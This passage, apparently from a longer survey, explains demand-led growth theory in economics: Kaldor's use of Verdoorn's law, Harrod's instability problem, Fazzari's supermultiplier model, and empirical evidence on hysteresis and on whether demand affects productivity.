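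*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), by Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel, describes a clear case of farms adopting machines when labour became scarce. At the end of 1964 the United States stopped admitting Mexican farm workers under a programme that had supplied nearly half a million seasonal workers a year at its height. Farm wages did not rise noticeably faster in the states that lost the most workers. Instead, tomato growers adopted mechanical harvesters that engineers had already developed, and some other growers switched crops.

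Post-Keynesian economists connect this mechanism to spending, because workers are scarce when demand is strong and easy to hire in a long slump. But labour can also become scarce for reasons unrelated to demand, as it did on those farms. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that countries whose workforces are ageing faster install more industrial robots. A model with full employment can explain that as well as a demand-led model can.

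### Verdoorn's law

By the 1960s Kaldor had stopped treating these influences one by one and looked for their combined result in the relationship between output growth and productivity growth. The Dutch economist Petrus Verdoorn had found such a relationship in manufacturing in 1949. According to Martinho's *The Verdoorn Law in the Portuguese Regions* (2011), Verdoorn estimated that each extra percentage point of output growth went with about 0.45 points of extra productivity growth, within a range of 0.41 to 0.57. Economists call this ratio the Verdoorn coefficient.

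Kaldor revived the idea in his 1966 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, which tried to explain why Britain was growing so slowly. He compared manufacturing in twelve rich countries between 1953–54 and 1963–64. Wulwick's recalculation gives

productivity growth = 1.05 + 0.48 × output growth

The equation accounts for 82 percent of the variation between countries. It implies that productivity grew by about 3 percent a year in a country whose manufacturing output grew by 4 percent, and by nearly 6 percent in one whose output grew by 10 percent. Employment also rose faster in the second country, so its growth did not come at the expense of jobs.

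Kaldor took from his teacher Allyn Young the idea that a larger market lets firms specialise. A small market may support one general engineering firm, while a large one supports separate makers of gears, pumps and measuring instruments. Kaldor stressed that he had found "a dynamic rather than a static relationship", because faster growth also brings learning and new equipment. McCombie and Spreafico calculate that, with a coefficient of 0.5 and capital growing as fast as output, a country that increased its labour and capital by 10 percent would raise its output by about 16 percent, including the effects of specialisation, learning and new equipment.

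The idea influenced policy. In 1966 Britain's Labour government, which Kaldor was advising, introduced a payroll tax on services and a small subsidy for manufacturing jobs. One official aim was faster growth, and Kaldor expected a worker who moved into manufacturing to make the other workers there more productive.

### The feedback loop

Verdoorn's law becomes a theory of demand-led growth when higher productivity also raises sales. A country whose firms become more productive can sell its goods more cheaply abroad, so its exports and output grow faster, which raises productivity again. Kaldor called this cumulative causation. In *A Kaldorian Theory of Economic Growth*, McCombie (2013) treats exports as the most important part of demand.

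Let g be output growth and p productivity growth, both in percent a year, with invented numbers:

g = 1 + 0.5p
p = 1 + 0.5g

The 1 in the equation for g is the growth in demand that doesn't depend on productivity, such as growth in foreign incomes. The 1 in the equation for p is progress that doesn't depend on output. Substituting one equation into the other gives g = 1.5 + 0.25g, so g and p both equal 2. Output and productivity both grow by 2 percent a year, so employment stays constant.

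If foreign incomes then grow faster, raising the demand term from 1 to 1.5, output growth rises by half a point at once. That raises productivity growth by a quarter of a point, which raises output growth by another eighth of a point. Each further round is a quarter the size of the last, so the economy settles at g = 2.67 and p = 2.33, with employment growing by a third of a percent a year. Technology now improves faster without any additional discoveries. Growth would rise without limit only if the product of the two coefficients were 1 or more.

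Faster exogenous progress, by contrast, reduces employment in the model. If the exogenous term in the productivity equation rises from 1 to 1.5 and the demand term stays at 1, productivity growth (p) settles at 2.67 percent and output growth (g) at 2.33 percent. Output grows faster than before, but employment shrinks by a third of a percent a year because sales grow more slowly than productivity.

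Employment can't indefinitely grow faster than the supply of workers, a limit on the loop that the equations leave out. Kaldor originally thought that Britain had run short of labour for its factories, but decided in 1975 that he had been wrong. If his original view was right, extra demand would have raised prices or imports instead of productivity.

### Which way the cause runs

Kaldor's estimate may reflect reverse causation. Faster productivity growth raises output growth even in the Solow model, so the two would rise together even if demand had no effect on technology. An example with four invented countries shows how serious the problem is.

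| Country | Productivity growth | Employment growth | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 5 |

In this example, productivity growth comes entirely from outside the economy, and employment growth has no effect on it. Output growth is the sum of the two. Yet a line fitted through the four points, with output growth on the horizontal axis, has a slope of exactly 0.5. Kaldor's theory predicts a Verdoorn coefficient near 0.5, but he could have found one even if the theory was completely wrong.

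Robert Rowthorn, another Cambridge economist, argued in 1975 that Kaldor should have compared productivity growth with employment growth. If a growing workforce makes manufacturing more productive, productivity should grow faster where employment does. In the invented example it doesn't, and the slope is zero. Rowthorn found a slope of 0.63 for Kaldor's twelve countries. When he left out Japan, it fell to 0.18, too small to distinguish from zero with only eleven countries. Wulwick notes that the OECD published productivity figures for twelve countries, and that Kaldor replaced one of them, Ireland, with Japan.

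Kaldor replied that Rowthorn had cause and effect reversed. Firms hire people to meet demand, so output growth sets employment growth, and Rowthorn's method was bound to understate the effect. Wulwick repeated the calculation on Kaldor's assumption and got slopes of 0.93 with Japan and 0.73 without. On this calculation the law no longer depends on one country, although the evidence without Japan is only borderline. The calculation does not test Kaldor's assumption, because if output growth is the cause, his 0.48 implies a slope of about 0.92 by arithmetic alone (0.48 divided by 0.52).

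McCombie explains the same figures differently. Countries far behind the United States in the 1950s could copy its methods, so their productivity rose quickly, their prices fell relative to other countries' and they sold more. This explanation fits Japan well. But Wulwick calculates that each extra percentage point of productivity growth would then have to raise output growth by 1.7 points, more than lower prices alone seem able to explain. Productivity growth and output growth probably each raised the other, as Kaldor accepted.

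The relationship also weakened. The Cambridge researchers Francis Cripps and Roger Tarling confirmed it for 1951–64 with more data, but did not find it for 1965–70. They had used employment growth, as Rowthorn recommended, but Kaldor admitted that his own method found nothing reliable in those years either. His followers suggested that the law needs full employment or steady growth in capital. These conditions make the law hard to refute, and they would be more convincing if someone had proposed them before the relationship failed.

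### Newer tests

Recent researchers have more data and better methods, but their estimates still depend heavily on both. In *Kaldor 3.0*, Antenucci, Deleidi and Paternesi Meloni (2020) tested an extended version of the technical progress function that includes Verdoorn's law and found coefficients of 0.4 to 0.6 for a group of countries, close to Kaldor's. Martinho's estimates for five Portuguese regions between 1986 and 1994 vary much more. The coefficient is 0.61 for nine manufacturing industries combined, but ranges from −0.13 in electrical goods to 1.11 in paper. Rowthorn's method gives a slope of −0.28 for the same nine industries, which means productivity grew more slowly where employment grew faster.

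Yearly figures like Martinho's push the Verdoorn coefficient towards 1 because firms keep idle staff when orders drop, so output and output per worker fall together. Kaldor reduced this problem by using average growth over ten years.

*Beyond the Coast* (Barbieri Góes and Barabuffi, 2026) examines China's 31 provincial-level regions from 2001 to 2021. Its basic model estimates how an unexpected change in output, investment per worker or output per worker (productivity) affects the other two over the next five years. Across all provinces, a 1 percent rise in output went with a 0.68 percent rise in productivity, averaged over the five years. The figure was 0.67 for 2001–10 and 0.76 for 2011–20. In the later decade it was 0.82 in the central provinces, 0.78 in the west and 0.63 on the richer east coast. The effect of investment per worker fell over time, from 0.31 to 0.15.

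These results depend on the assumption that a change in productivity cannot affect output within the same year. If a province's factories adopt better machines in March and produce more by December, the method treats the extra output as the cause and the higher productivity as the result. Errors in the data bias the results in the same direction. Barbieri Góes and Barabuffi calculate productivity by dividing each province's output by its workforce, so any overstatement of output also overstates productivity. Most of the effect appears in the first year, when these problems and the problem of idle staff are most severe.

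A fuller version of their model is closer to Kaldor's theory because it adds exports and government spending, which depend less on a province's own productivity. The effect of exports on productivity fell from 0.20 in 2001–10 to almost nothing in 2011–20, which fits poorly with the view that exports are the main source of demand. The effect of government spending rose from 0.31 to 0.40. Barbieri Góes and Barabuffi attribute this rise to the government's effort to develop poorer inland regions. But much of that effort went into roads and other infrastructure, which can raise productivity by improving supply, whether or not local firms have more customers.

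## The argument that demand sets long-run growth, premise by premise

Demand-led growth theory goes back to a problem in Roy Harrod's 1939 essay on economic dynamics, which Solow set out to correct in 1956. Investment adds to spending now and to what firms can produce later, so firms that invest today need more customers next year to keep the new machines busy. Harrod's "warranted rate" is the growth rate at which they find exactly enough customers. *Roy F. Harrod*, in The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, gives an example in which people save 10 percent of their income and the ratio of capital to output is 4, so the warranted rate is 10/4, or 2.5 percent a year.

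Suppose this economy produces 100 and invests the 10 that people save. The new machines can produce another 2.5, so if sales grow by only 2, some machines stand idle. Firms respond by cutting investment, but this makes the problem worse, as HET Website's *The Harrod-Domar Model* explains, because the people who build machines then earn less and buy less. Sales drop further and firms cut again. If people save a tenth of each extra dollar, every dollar cut from investment eventually reduces income by ten dollars. When sales are unexpectedly strong, firms invest more, which raises income and sales further.

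Harrod also defined a natural rate, the fastest growth that the labour force and technology allow. He saw "no inherent tendency" for the warranted rate to match it, and he expected frequent slumps when the warranted rate was higher.

Solow's model removes this mismatch, but Halsmayer and Hoover (2013), in *Solow's Harrod*, argue that it doesn't address Harrod's main concern, which was to explain why actual growth moves further and further from the warranted rate. That can happen however easily machines replace workers, but it cannot happen in Solow's model, because all saving there becomes investment. In Solow's account of Harrod, a fall in saving reduces investment and leaves fewer machines per worker, whereas in Harrod's own account, people who save less buy more, so sales exceed what firms expected and firms invest more.

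Real economies neither collapse nor explode, so a theory that keeps Harrod's instability has to explain what limits it. In Fazzari's theory, some spending grows regardless of what happens to income, and the natural growth rate changes because labour supply and productivity respond to unemployment. The theory needs three premises.

### Firms produce what they expect to sell

Under perfect competition, a firm can sell as much as it likes at the market price, so only its costs limit its output. Wheat farmers are roughly in this position, but Fazzari argues that almost every other firm sets its price by adding a margin to its costs and then produces what customers order. Even petrol stations, which sell nearly identical products, choose their prices. Since most firms have spare capacity, an extra unit costs them about as much as the last one, so more orders lead to more output instead of higher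 prices. Fazzari, Ferri and Variato (2018), in *Demand-Led Growth and Accommodating Supply*, note that US industry used 79 percent of its capacity on average between 1980 and 2016 and went above 85 percent in only two months.

However, what is true of one firm need not be true of the whole economy. Producing goods generates wages and profits equal to the value of the goods, so people always earn enough to buy everything the economy makes. An empty restaurant's missing customers may be spending the same money at the cinema. Defenders of the argument reply that people save part of their income, and these savings return as spending only if firms want to invest that much.

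Fazzari concedes that the premise does not by itself make growth demand-led. Firms that set their own prices produce less than they would under perfect competition because they have market power, not because total spending is too low. Most economists could accept the premise and still believe that spending soon recovers after a slump.

### Falling prices and interest rate cuts do not reliably restore full employment

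Economists have traditionally expected a recovery because wages and prices fall when goods go unsold and workers can't find jobs. If only apples get cheaper, people buy apples instead of oranges. But if every price falls, there is nothing to switch away from, and incomes fall too, because each price is somebody's income. Standard theory therefore relies on a less direct effect, through interest rates. When prices are lower, people need less cash for their shopping, so more money is available to lend, which lowers interest rates and increases spending.

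Debt makes falling wages and prices less likely to stabilise spending. A household that earns $50,000 and has debts of $200,000 owes four years' income. If all wages and prices fall by 10 percent, it earns $45,000 and still owes $200,000, or 4.4 years' income. Its creditors gain, but their spending probably rises by less than the household's falls. People who expect prices to keep falling also have a reason to postpone purchases. Fazzari notes that economists have hardly tested whether flexible prices stabilise spending. In a small model that he and John Caskey fitted to data in 1992, more flexible prices made the economy slightly less stable.

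Most mainstream economists now rely on central banks instead. When unemployment is high, the central bank cuts interest rates until spending returns to the level that supply allows. Fazzari doubts that these cuts raise any large category of spending enough.

- **Consumption.** This is the largest category, and even purchases of new cars, which people often make on credit, barely respond. Fazzari calculates that the fall of nearly 4 points in US car loan rates during the 2008 recession should have raised spending on cars by 0.05 percent of GDP. The number of vehicles sold fell by almost 40 percent.
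- **Business investment.** Firms invest mainly in response to sales, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *When Demand Shapes Supply* also reports. Between 1985 and 2013, interest rates on US corporate and government bonds fell by 9 to 10 points, while the return that firms required from new projects hardly changed.
- **Housing.** Home building does respond to interest rates, but it has rarely exceeded 5 percent of US GDP since 1980. Mortgage rates also follow the central bank only part of the way. Between 2007 and 2009 the Federal Reserve cut its main rate by 4.9 points and the thirty-year mortgage rate fell by 1.3.

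Even a successful interest rate cut raises the level of spending but not its long-run growth. A lower rate makes a larger stock of houses and machines worthwhile, but the extra investment stops once builders and firms have added that stock. To make spending grow faster for decades, a central bank would have to keep cutting, and rates would eventually reach zero.

A good deal of statistical evidence contradicts Fazzari here. In *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks* (2004), Christina and David Romer used records of Federal Reserve meetings to work out how much the Fed had meant to change interest rates. They removed the part of each change that the Fed's own forecasts could explain, because the Fed cuts rates when it expects a recession, and a simple comparison would make the cut look like the cause of the recession. They found that a change of one percentage point alters industrial production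 by about 4 percent within two years. The Fed's average cut in the four US recessions since 1988 was almost 4.6 points. If the effect is proportional, a cut of that size would raise industrial production by about 18 percent, enough to end most recessions.

Fazzari replies that economists do not agree on such estimates. Valerie Ramey questioned in a 2016 review whether statistical studies of this type can isolate the effect of monetary policy, and Christian Wolf wrote in 2020 that a consensus "remains elusive". Fazzari relies more on history. After 2001 the Fed cut its rate to 1 percent, and the recovery was slow and created few jobs. After 2008 it cut the rate almost to zero, and output had still not returned to its earlier trend when the pandemic began. He also partly blames the repeated cuts for the household debt that led to the 2008 crisis.

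The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Central banks make their deepest cuts in the worst slumps, so a slow recovery after a deep cut is little evidence of how slow it would have been without one. In the early 1980s, the Fed also raised interest rates sharply to stop inflation, and a severe recession followed. High interest rates may be better at ending a boom than low ones are at ending a slump, and that would be enough for Fazzari, because he claims only that monetary policy is unreliable. He calls his own answer "ambiguous". Of the three premises, this one separates him most clearly from the mainstream and is probably the least secure.

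### Autonomous demand and the supermultiplier

If neither prices nor interest rates pull spending towards what the economy can produce, something else must determine how spending grows. Most spending can't, because it follows income. Post-Keynesian economists therefore look for autonomous demand, which is spending that neither depends on current income nor adds to firms' capacity. According to *Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki counted government spending and net exports to poorer countries as autonomous demand, and consumer credit is a useful addition to his list.

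Palley (2018), in *The economics of the super-multiplier*, starts with the ordinary multiplier from introductory textbooks. Let Z be autonomous demand and s the share of income that people save or pay in tax. Each dollar of autonomous spending becomes somebody's income, and that person spends part of it, which becomes income for somebody else. The total is

Y = Z/s

With s = 0.4, a dollar of autonomous demand supports $2.50 of output.

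The supermultiplier also includes the investment that firms make to keep up with sales. If firms want v units of capital for each unit of yearly output, sales grow at rate g and a fraction d of capital wears out each year, then investment takes up a share v(g + d) of output. This spending also becomes income, so

Y = Z/(s − v(g + d))

If v = 2, d = 8 percent and g = 2 percent, investment is 20 percent of output, and each dollar of autonomous demand supports $5 of output. An economy with $4 trillion of autonomous demand produces $20 trillion, made up of $12 trillion of consumption, $4 trillion of investment and the original $4 trillion.

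As long as the multiplier is constant, output grows at the same rate as autonomous demand. If growth in autonomous demand rises from 2 to 3 percent a year, output growth at first rises by less, because autonomous demand is only a fifth of the total. Growth in consumption and investment then catches up, and output growth also settles at 3 percent.

More saving lowers the long-run level of output, whereas in Solow's model it raises it. If s rises from 0.40 to 0.42, each dollar of autonomous demand supports only $4.55 of output, so output ends up 9 percent below its old path. In both models, growth eventually returns to its old rate.

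Autonomous demand can also limit Harrod's instability. When sales disappoint and firms cut investment, government spending and exports keep growing. As their share of total spending rises, the total falls more slowly and eventually recovers. Skott (2019), in *Autonomous demand, Harrodian instability and the supply side*, objects that this effect is weak unless autonomous demand is a large part of the economy. Fazzari, Ferri and Variato calculate that it must be 21 to 24 percent of output for their model to be stable, if firms take two years to correct half of any error in their sales forecasts or their capital stock. They put US autonomous demand at more than 40 percent, counting government purchases (18 percent of GDP in 2016), exports (12 percent) and most spending on pensions and health programmes (about 15 percent).

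That seems a comfortable margin, but it depends on their assumption that firms want only 0.8 units of capital per unit of output, a number they admit is hard to establish. A higher number makes the model less stable. To get stability, Palley instead has to assume that firms believe the theory and so expect sales to grow at the same rate as autonomous demand. Firms with that expectation do not overreact to a bad year.

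### Labour supply and productivity adapt to demand

An economy cannot sell more than it can make, so demand can set the pace of growth for decades only if supply follows it. Fazzari assumes that supply responds to u, the previous year's unemployment rate:

growth of labour supply = θ0 − θ1u

growth of labour productivity = φ0 − φ1u

When unemployment is low, jobs are easier to find and wages are better, so more people look for work and more immigrants arrive. Productivity grows faster for the reasons that Kaldor and others gave, such as learning from production and the wish to save scarce labour. The terms θ0 and φ0 cover whatever does not depend on unemployment, such as population ageing and advances in science. The model therefore still contains some exogenous technological progress. Adding the two equations gives

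growth of supply = (θ0 + φ0) − (θ1 + φ1)u

If demand grows at rate g, unemployment keeps changing until supply grows at rate g as well, which happens at

u = ((θ0 + φ0) − g)/(θ1 + φ1)

Fazzari's latest estimates imply that θ1 + φ1 is about 1.4. Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year with 6 percent unemployment, and demand growth then rises to 3 percent. Firms need more workers, so unemployment falls. Each 0.1-point fall raises supply growth by 0.14 points. When unemployment reaches 5.3 percent, supply is also growing by 3 percent, so unemployment stops falling. The extra point of growth has lowered unemployment by only 0.7 points (1/1.4), and about two-thirds of the extra point comes from higher productivity growth.

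The model has no single natural rate of unemployment, since unemployment can be stable at 6 percent or 5.3 percent depending on how fast demand grows. A one-time rise in the level of spending lowers unemployment only for a while. Supply grows faster until it catches up, and unemployment then returns to its old rate with output permanently higher. A slump does the reverse, so the usual signs of weak demand can disappear while output stays lower. CBO now estimates that US output was back at its potential by late 2019. But in 2017, output was still more than 10 percent below the potential that CBO had projected in early 2007. The gap closed partly because CBO lowered its estimate of potential output.

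The equations hold these responses fixed forever, which seems too strong. Low unemployment can bring people into the labour force only until everyone who might want a job is in it. After that, only immigration can keep raising the labour force's growth rate. The productivity equation has the same weakness that Charles Jones found in Romer's model. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, permanently low unemployment might raise the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate. Demand would then still have a lasting effect on output, as in theories of hysteresis, but would not set the long-run growth rate.

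### How far labour supply limits demand

Skott thinks that many post-Keynesian models leave out workers almost completely. In a boom, he argues, firms have little reason to build a factory if they cannot find people to run it. Tight labour markets also strengthen workers' bargaining position, which can make employers less willing to expand. In work with Ben Zipperer on US data, he found that higher employment goes with slower growth of both capital and output. On this view, the labour market pulls the warranted rate towards the natural rate from above. Skott warns economists who criticise the mainstream for ignoring demand not to make the opposite mistake, "a reverse Say's law" in which people can always get whatever they are willing to buy. (Say's law is the old doctrine that supply creates its own demand.)

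Fazzari accepts that demand sets growth only up to a ceiling, because unemployment cannot fall below some minimum. People need time to find jobs, and very low unemployment may push up inflation. The ceiling depends on this minimum, which he does not estimate, and on how strongly supply responds to demand.

If unemployment cannot fall below 4 percent, the economy that grows by 2 percent a year with 6 percent unemployment can grow by at most 4.8 percent a year when the response is 1.4. Fazzari, Ferri and Variato used weaker responses in their 2018 paper, so that unemployment had to fall by 2 points for each extra point of growth. With those responses the ceiling is 3 percent, and demand can raise growth by at most 1 point instead of 2.8.

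The higher ceiling is hard to believe for a rich country with an ageing population. Extending the same straight line to zero unemployment gives growth of more than 10 percent a year, so the line must flatten somewhere, but nobody knows where. The two economists' views of tight labour markets also conflict less than they seem to, because a shortage of workers may both encourage a firm to buy a labour-saving machine and discourage it from opening a second factory. The effect on total growth depends on which response is larger.

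### Mainstream models in which slumps slow innovation

Some mainstream economists also believe that weak demand reduces technological progress. In *Stagnation Traps* (2018), Gianluca Benigno and Luca Fornaro modeled an economy in which research drives growth and unemployment is possible. Firms innovate to earn profits, so weak sales reduce innovation and productivity grows slowly. Households that expect slow income growth save more, which keeps sales weak. The central bank would normally cut interest rates, but it cannot cut them enough when they are already close to zero. The economy can then remain in this state indefinitely, with high unemployment and slow growth, even though it could have full employment and fast growth if people expected them.

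In Benigno and Fornaro's model, households are right to be pessimistic because their pessimism is self-fulfilling. A government can break the cycle by supporting innovation strongly enough to change people's expectations. In Fazzari's simple model, by contrast, faster innovation would raise unemployment unless demand also grew faster.

The 2019 model by Anzoategui and colleagues has no such permanent trap. A temporary disturbance leads people to hold safe assets instead of spending. Firms then adopt new techniques more slowly, and productivity falls behind for years. The limit on how far the central bank can cut interest rates makes the damage worse. Long-run growth still depends on supply, because the disturbance eventually passes and the central bank can stabilize demand again.

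These economists therefore accept that demand affects supply, but they think monetary policy fails only in unusual conditions. In the post-Keynesian account, it can fail with interest rates at 5 percent. Fazzari and González (2023), in *How large are hysteresis effects?*, tried to tell these views apart by estimating their model without the years when US interest rates were close to zero. The estimated response of labour supply and productivity to unemployment became slightly stronger. This is evidence that demand can affect supply even when interest rates are not close to zero. It is weaker evidence that monetary policy was failing in the remaining years, because the model doesn't include interest rates and so can't be used to measure what the Fed achieved.

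### What sets the growth of autonomous demand

In the supermultiplier model, output grows at the same rate as autonomous demand, and the model takes that rate as given. Palley calls its cause "the great unanswered question". Solow likewise took the growth of technology as given, so the demand-led model may only have moved the unexplained term from supply to demand. Palley adds that if unemployment or the division of income between wages and profits affects autonomous demand, the model loses its distinctive result and closely resembles older post-Keynesian models.

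Skott goes further and doubts that any large part of spending is autonomous over the long run. He considers the usual candidates in turn.

| Type of spending | Why it might be autonomous | Skott's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | They depend on incomes abroad | The world as a whole has no exports |
| Consumption by the rich | They can draw on their wealth | Luxury sales fell by over a third in late 2008 |
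| Housing | Population growth creates a need for homes | In the long run it grows about as fast as GDP, not as fast as population |
| Government spending | Governments can tax, borrow and create money | Governments change it in response to the economy |

His point about exports is hard to answer. Kaldor could explain Britain's slow growth by its weak exports, but demand for those exports depends on growth in other countries. The world as a whole has no exports, so there the theory has to rely mainly on government spending and on private spending financed by credit or wealth.

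Fazzari accepts that assuming a single, steadily growing component of demand is too simple. He expects different kinds of spending to grow at different rates that change over time. He also cites Guilherme Morlin, Nikolas Passos and Riccardo Pariboni, who argued in 2022 that the ultimate causes of growth are the political and social forces behind autonomous demand. Solow defended his own model in a similar way, arguing that a rate can be exogenous to the equations and still have causes that historians understand. The demand-led version has a practical advantage, because a government can decide how fast its own spending grows but cannot simply decide how fast technology improves.

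But governments usually consider the state of the economy when they make that decision. Suppose a finance ministry raises spending whenever unemployment is above 5 percent and holds it back whenever it is below. Over the years, its spending will grow at whatever rate labour supply and productivity allow at 5 percent unemployment. Output will grow at the same rate as government spending, as the supermultiplier implies, but supply will determine that rate.

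The ministry's choice of unemployment target would still affect long-run growth if supply responds to unemployment as strongly as Fazzari estimates. With a response of 1.4, a government that aimed for 4 percent unemployment instead of 5 would get 1.4 points of extra growth every year. If the true response is close to zero, the lower target would raise employment but barely change the growth rate.

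## Whether demand changes productivity: the evidence

Few episodes let economists measure how strongly labour supply and productivity respond to demand. Economists need a change in spending that technology did not cause, since better technology can raise both sales and productivity. They also have to follow the effects for about a decade, because productivity drops in almost any slump while firms keep idle staff, and recovers when orders return.

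They must also separate productivity from employment. If a slump leaves output 5 percent lower for good, 5 percent fewer people may be working, each producing as much as before, or just as many people may be working but each producing 5 percent less. Economists call both outcomes hysteresis, but Kaldor's and Fazzari's theories of technology require a fall in output per worker. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers popularised the idea of hysteresis in 1986 to explain why European unemployment had settled at a higher level after each recession. Most economists lost interest during the calmer decades that followed, then returned to the idea when output failed to recover after 2008.

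### The United States after 2007

By CBO's current estimate, US output fell about 6 percent short of its potential in the recession and later caught up. Fazzari points out that, measured against the path CBO projected in early 2007, the shortfall grew to more than 10 percent and did not shrink before the projection ended in 2017. CBO's forecasters already knew that baby boomers would begin to retire during the decade, so ageing alone should not have surprised them. Fazzari concludes that years of weak demand damaged both labour supply and productivity.

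Robert Gordon, John Fernald and other economists argue instead, from the same figures, that growth was already slowing before the crisis and that the boom of the mid-2000s hid the slowdown. If so, CBO's forecast was too high from the start. An error of 1 percentage point a year would have put projected output about 10 percent too high by 2017 even without the crisis.

The timing of the shortfall doesn't settle whether hysteresis or a forecasting error caused it. The shortfall opened quickly and a forecasting error builds up slowly, which seems to favour hysteresis, but a fading slump and a growing error can add up to a constant shortfall. If the forecast was too high by 1 point a year, the error would explain about 2 points of the 10-point gap in 2009 and all of it in 2017, while the true shortfall shrank from 8 points to nothing. If the error was smaller, both explanations are partly right.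 That would fit the estimates of Anzoategui and colleagues, in which the slowdowns before and after the crisis had different causes. One crisis in one country cannot show how much each contributed.

### Weak spending or lower potential

Even if the slump caused the whole shortfall, it may have done so by permanently reducing spending, with little effect on what the economy could produce. Suppose output settles at 95 after a slump, when it would otherwise have been 100. One explanation is that the slump destroyed capacity, so the economy can produce only 95 even though spending has returned to 100. In that case, customers compete for scarce goods and employers for scarce workers, so wages and prices rise faster and the central bank raises interest rates.

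Another explanation is that capacity is still 100 and spending has stayed at 95. Factories and shops are then partly idle, wages and prices rise slowly, and the central bank keeps interest rates low. Output is 95 either way, but a government could restore the missing 5 percent by spending more if capacity were intact, whereas it would mostly raise prices if capacity had fallen.

The United States in the early 2010s looked much more like an economy with idle capacity than one at full capacity. Inflation and wage growth were low, and the Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate close to zero until the end of 2015. Low output after 2007 is therefore good evidence that a slump can depress spending for years, but weak evidence that it damaged technology. In Fazzari's theory, weak spending can first leave capacity idle and then gradually reduce it. To test whether it does reduce capacity, economists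 have to measure productivity directly.

### Jobs or output per worker

*Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is unreliable to assume, as Blanchard and Quah did, that only supply disturbances have lasting effects on output. In US data for 1949 to 1982, the disturbance with lasting effects moved output and prices in opposite directions, as a supply disturbance should, but in data for 1983 to 2019 it moved them in the same direction, as a demand disturbance should.

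They therefore use price data to distinguish demand disturbances from supply disturbances. If output and prices move together in the first two quarters, they classify the disturbance as demand, and if the two move in opposite directions, as supply. Either type may have lasting effects. In the data from 1983 onwards, demand disturbances with lasting effects explain more than half of the variation in output at every horizon up to ten years, and they were the main cause of the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2008.

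After such a disturbance, employment and investment stay lower permanently. More people are out of work for over six months, some stop looking for work, and more apply for disability benefits, which few people give up once they receive them. But output per worker hardly changes, at first or after ten years. Nearly all of its long-run movement comes from supply disturbances. The version published in 2025 keeps these main conclusions.

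A constant average can hide changes that cancel out. A firm might have 80 skilled workers who each produce 1 unit an hour and 20 trainees who each produce half a unit, for an average of 0.9. If the firm lays off the trainees, the average rises to 1, although nobody has become better at the job. If it also puts off buying new equipment, and its technology ends up 10 percent less efficient than it would have been, the average falls back to 0.9.

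Furlanetto and colleagues found something like this in the whole economy. At first, the workers who remain have more machines each and are better educated on average, which raises output per worker, while idle machines and underused staff lower it. Later the machines and staff are busy again, but years of weak investment have reduced the amount of equipment per worker. TFP, corrected for idle capacity, also ends up below its old path, possibly because research spending falls for years. So their finding for output per worker is evidence against a large effect on living standards per job, but it does not show that technology was unaffected.

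The results also depend on when the data begin. If the sample starts in 1978 instead of 1983, demand disturbances with lasting effects become much less important for output. Output and inflation moved sharply in opposite directions between 1978 and 1982, and those few years affect the estimates more than the decades of small fluctuations that followed. Furlanetto and colleagues think a more uniform period gives a fairer answer. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for hysteresis comes mainly from one country in an unusually calm period with only three recessions.

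Fazzari and González reach nearly the opposite conclusion about productivity from US data for 1959 to 2019. They built a demand-led growth model and chose values for its 11 unknown parameters that made the simulated economy most like the real one in 23 respects, such as how closely employment and productivity follow output. They did not try to isolate particular changes in demand. Fazzari's figure of 0.7 points less unemployment for each extra point of growth comes from the published 2025 version, in which most of the response comes from productivity. Even at the weak end of the statistical margin, each extra point of growth requires unemployment to fall by less than a point.

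Idle staff could produce a result like this, because firms may keep workers they don't need when unemployment is high, which lowers measured productivity. In their 2023 version, Fazzari and González therefore repeated the estimate using only swings in the data lasting 8 to 20 years. An extra point of unemployment lowered productivity growth by about 0.8 points a year, compared with about 1 point in ordinary business cycles. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson had already found a long-run link of about this size and wrote that they knew of no compelling explanation for it. Fazzari and González propose demand as the explanation.

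But every disturbance in their model is a change in demand, so if better technology raised productivity growth and unemployment fell as a result, the model would still attribute the faster growth to demand. Furlanetto and colleagues allow for supply disturbances and attribute almost all lasting changes in output per worker to them.

The estimate also looks too large for the years after 2008. US unemployment averaged about 9 percent from 2009 to 2012, 3 points above the average in Fazzari and González's data. If each extra point lowers annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1 point, productivity would have been 9 to 12 percent lower after those four years. That is about the entire shortfall from CBO's 2007 forecast, so the loss of jobs and an earlier slowdown would explain none of it. Low unemployment later in the decade would have made up some of the loss, but productivity's true response to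 unemployment is probably smaller than estimated.

### Interest rates, research and productivity

A country's interest rates sometimes depend on another country's, which provides a cleaner test. A country that fixes its exchange rate to another currency and lets money move freely across its borders has to follow the other country's interest rates fairly closely, or investors will move their money to wherever it earns more. When the anchor country raises rates to deal with its own problems, rates also rise in the country with the fixed exchange rate, and that country's own economy did not cause the rise.

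Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2020), in *The Long-Run Effects of Monetary Policy*, studied such episodes in 17 rich countries over 125 years and found that output had still not returned to its earlier trend twelve years after a rate rise. Capital and TFP followed much the same path, even when TFP was corrected for idle capacity, but total hours worked recovered sooner. The lasting damage was therefore mainly to productivity, whereas Furlanetto and colleagues found it mainly in employment.

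A known flaw in the method is that a rate rise in the anchor country also makes people there buy less from abroad, so its partner loses exports as well as facing higher interest rates. Jordà and colleagues used a trade model to work out how large this effect could be and adjusted for it. The flaw matters less here than it would for measuring what central banks can do, because lost exports also reduce demand.

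Raising interest rates had lasting effects, but cutting them did not. This partly supports Fazzari, who doubts that central banks can reliably restore spending by cutting rates. But it fits poorly with his equations, in which strong demand speeds up productivity growth exactly as much as weak demand slows it.

In *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, Ma and Zimmermann (2023) looked for a link between spending and technology itself. They used Romer and Romer's measure of US interest rate changes from 1969 to 2007. The table gives their results for a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates.

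| Measure | Largest fall | When |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in research, software and similar assets, whole economy | About 1 percent | Within 2 years |
| Research spending by listed companies | About 3 percent | After 2 to 3 years |
| Venture capital, which funds young companies | About 25 percent | Within 1 to 3 years |
| Patents in important technologies | Up to 9 percent | After 2 to 4 years |
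| An index of innovation based on the value of patents | Up to 9 percent | After 2 to 4 years |

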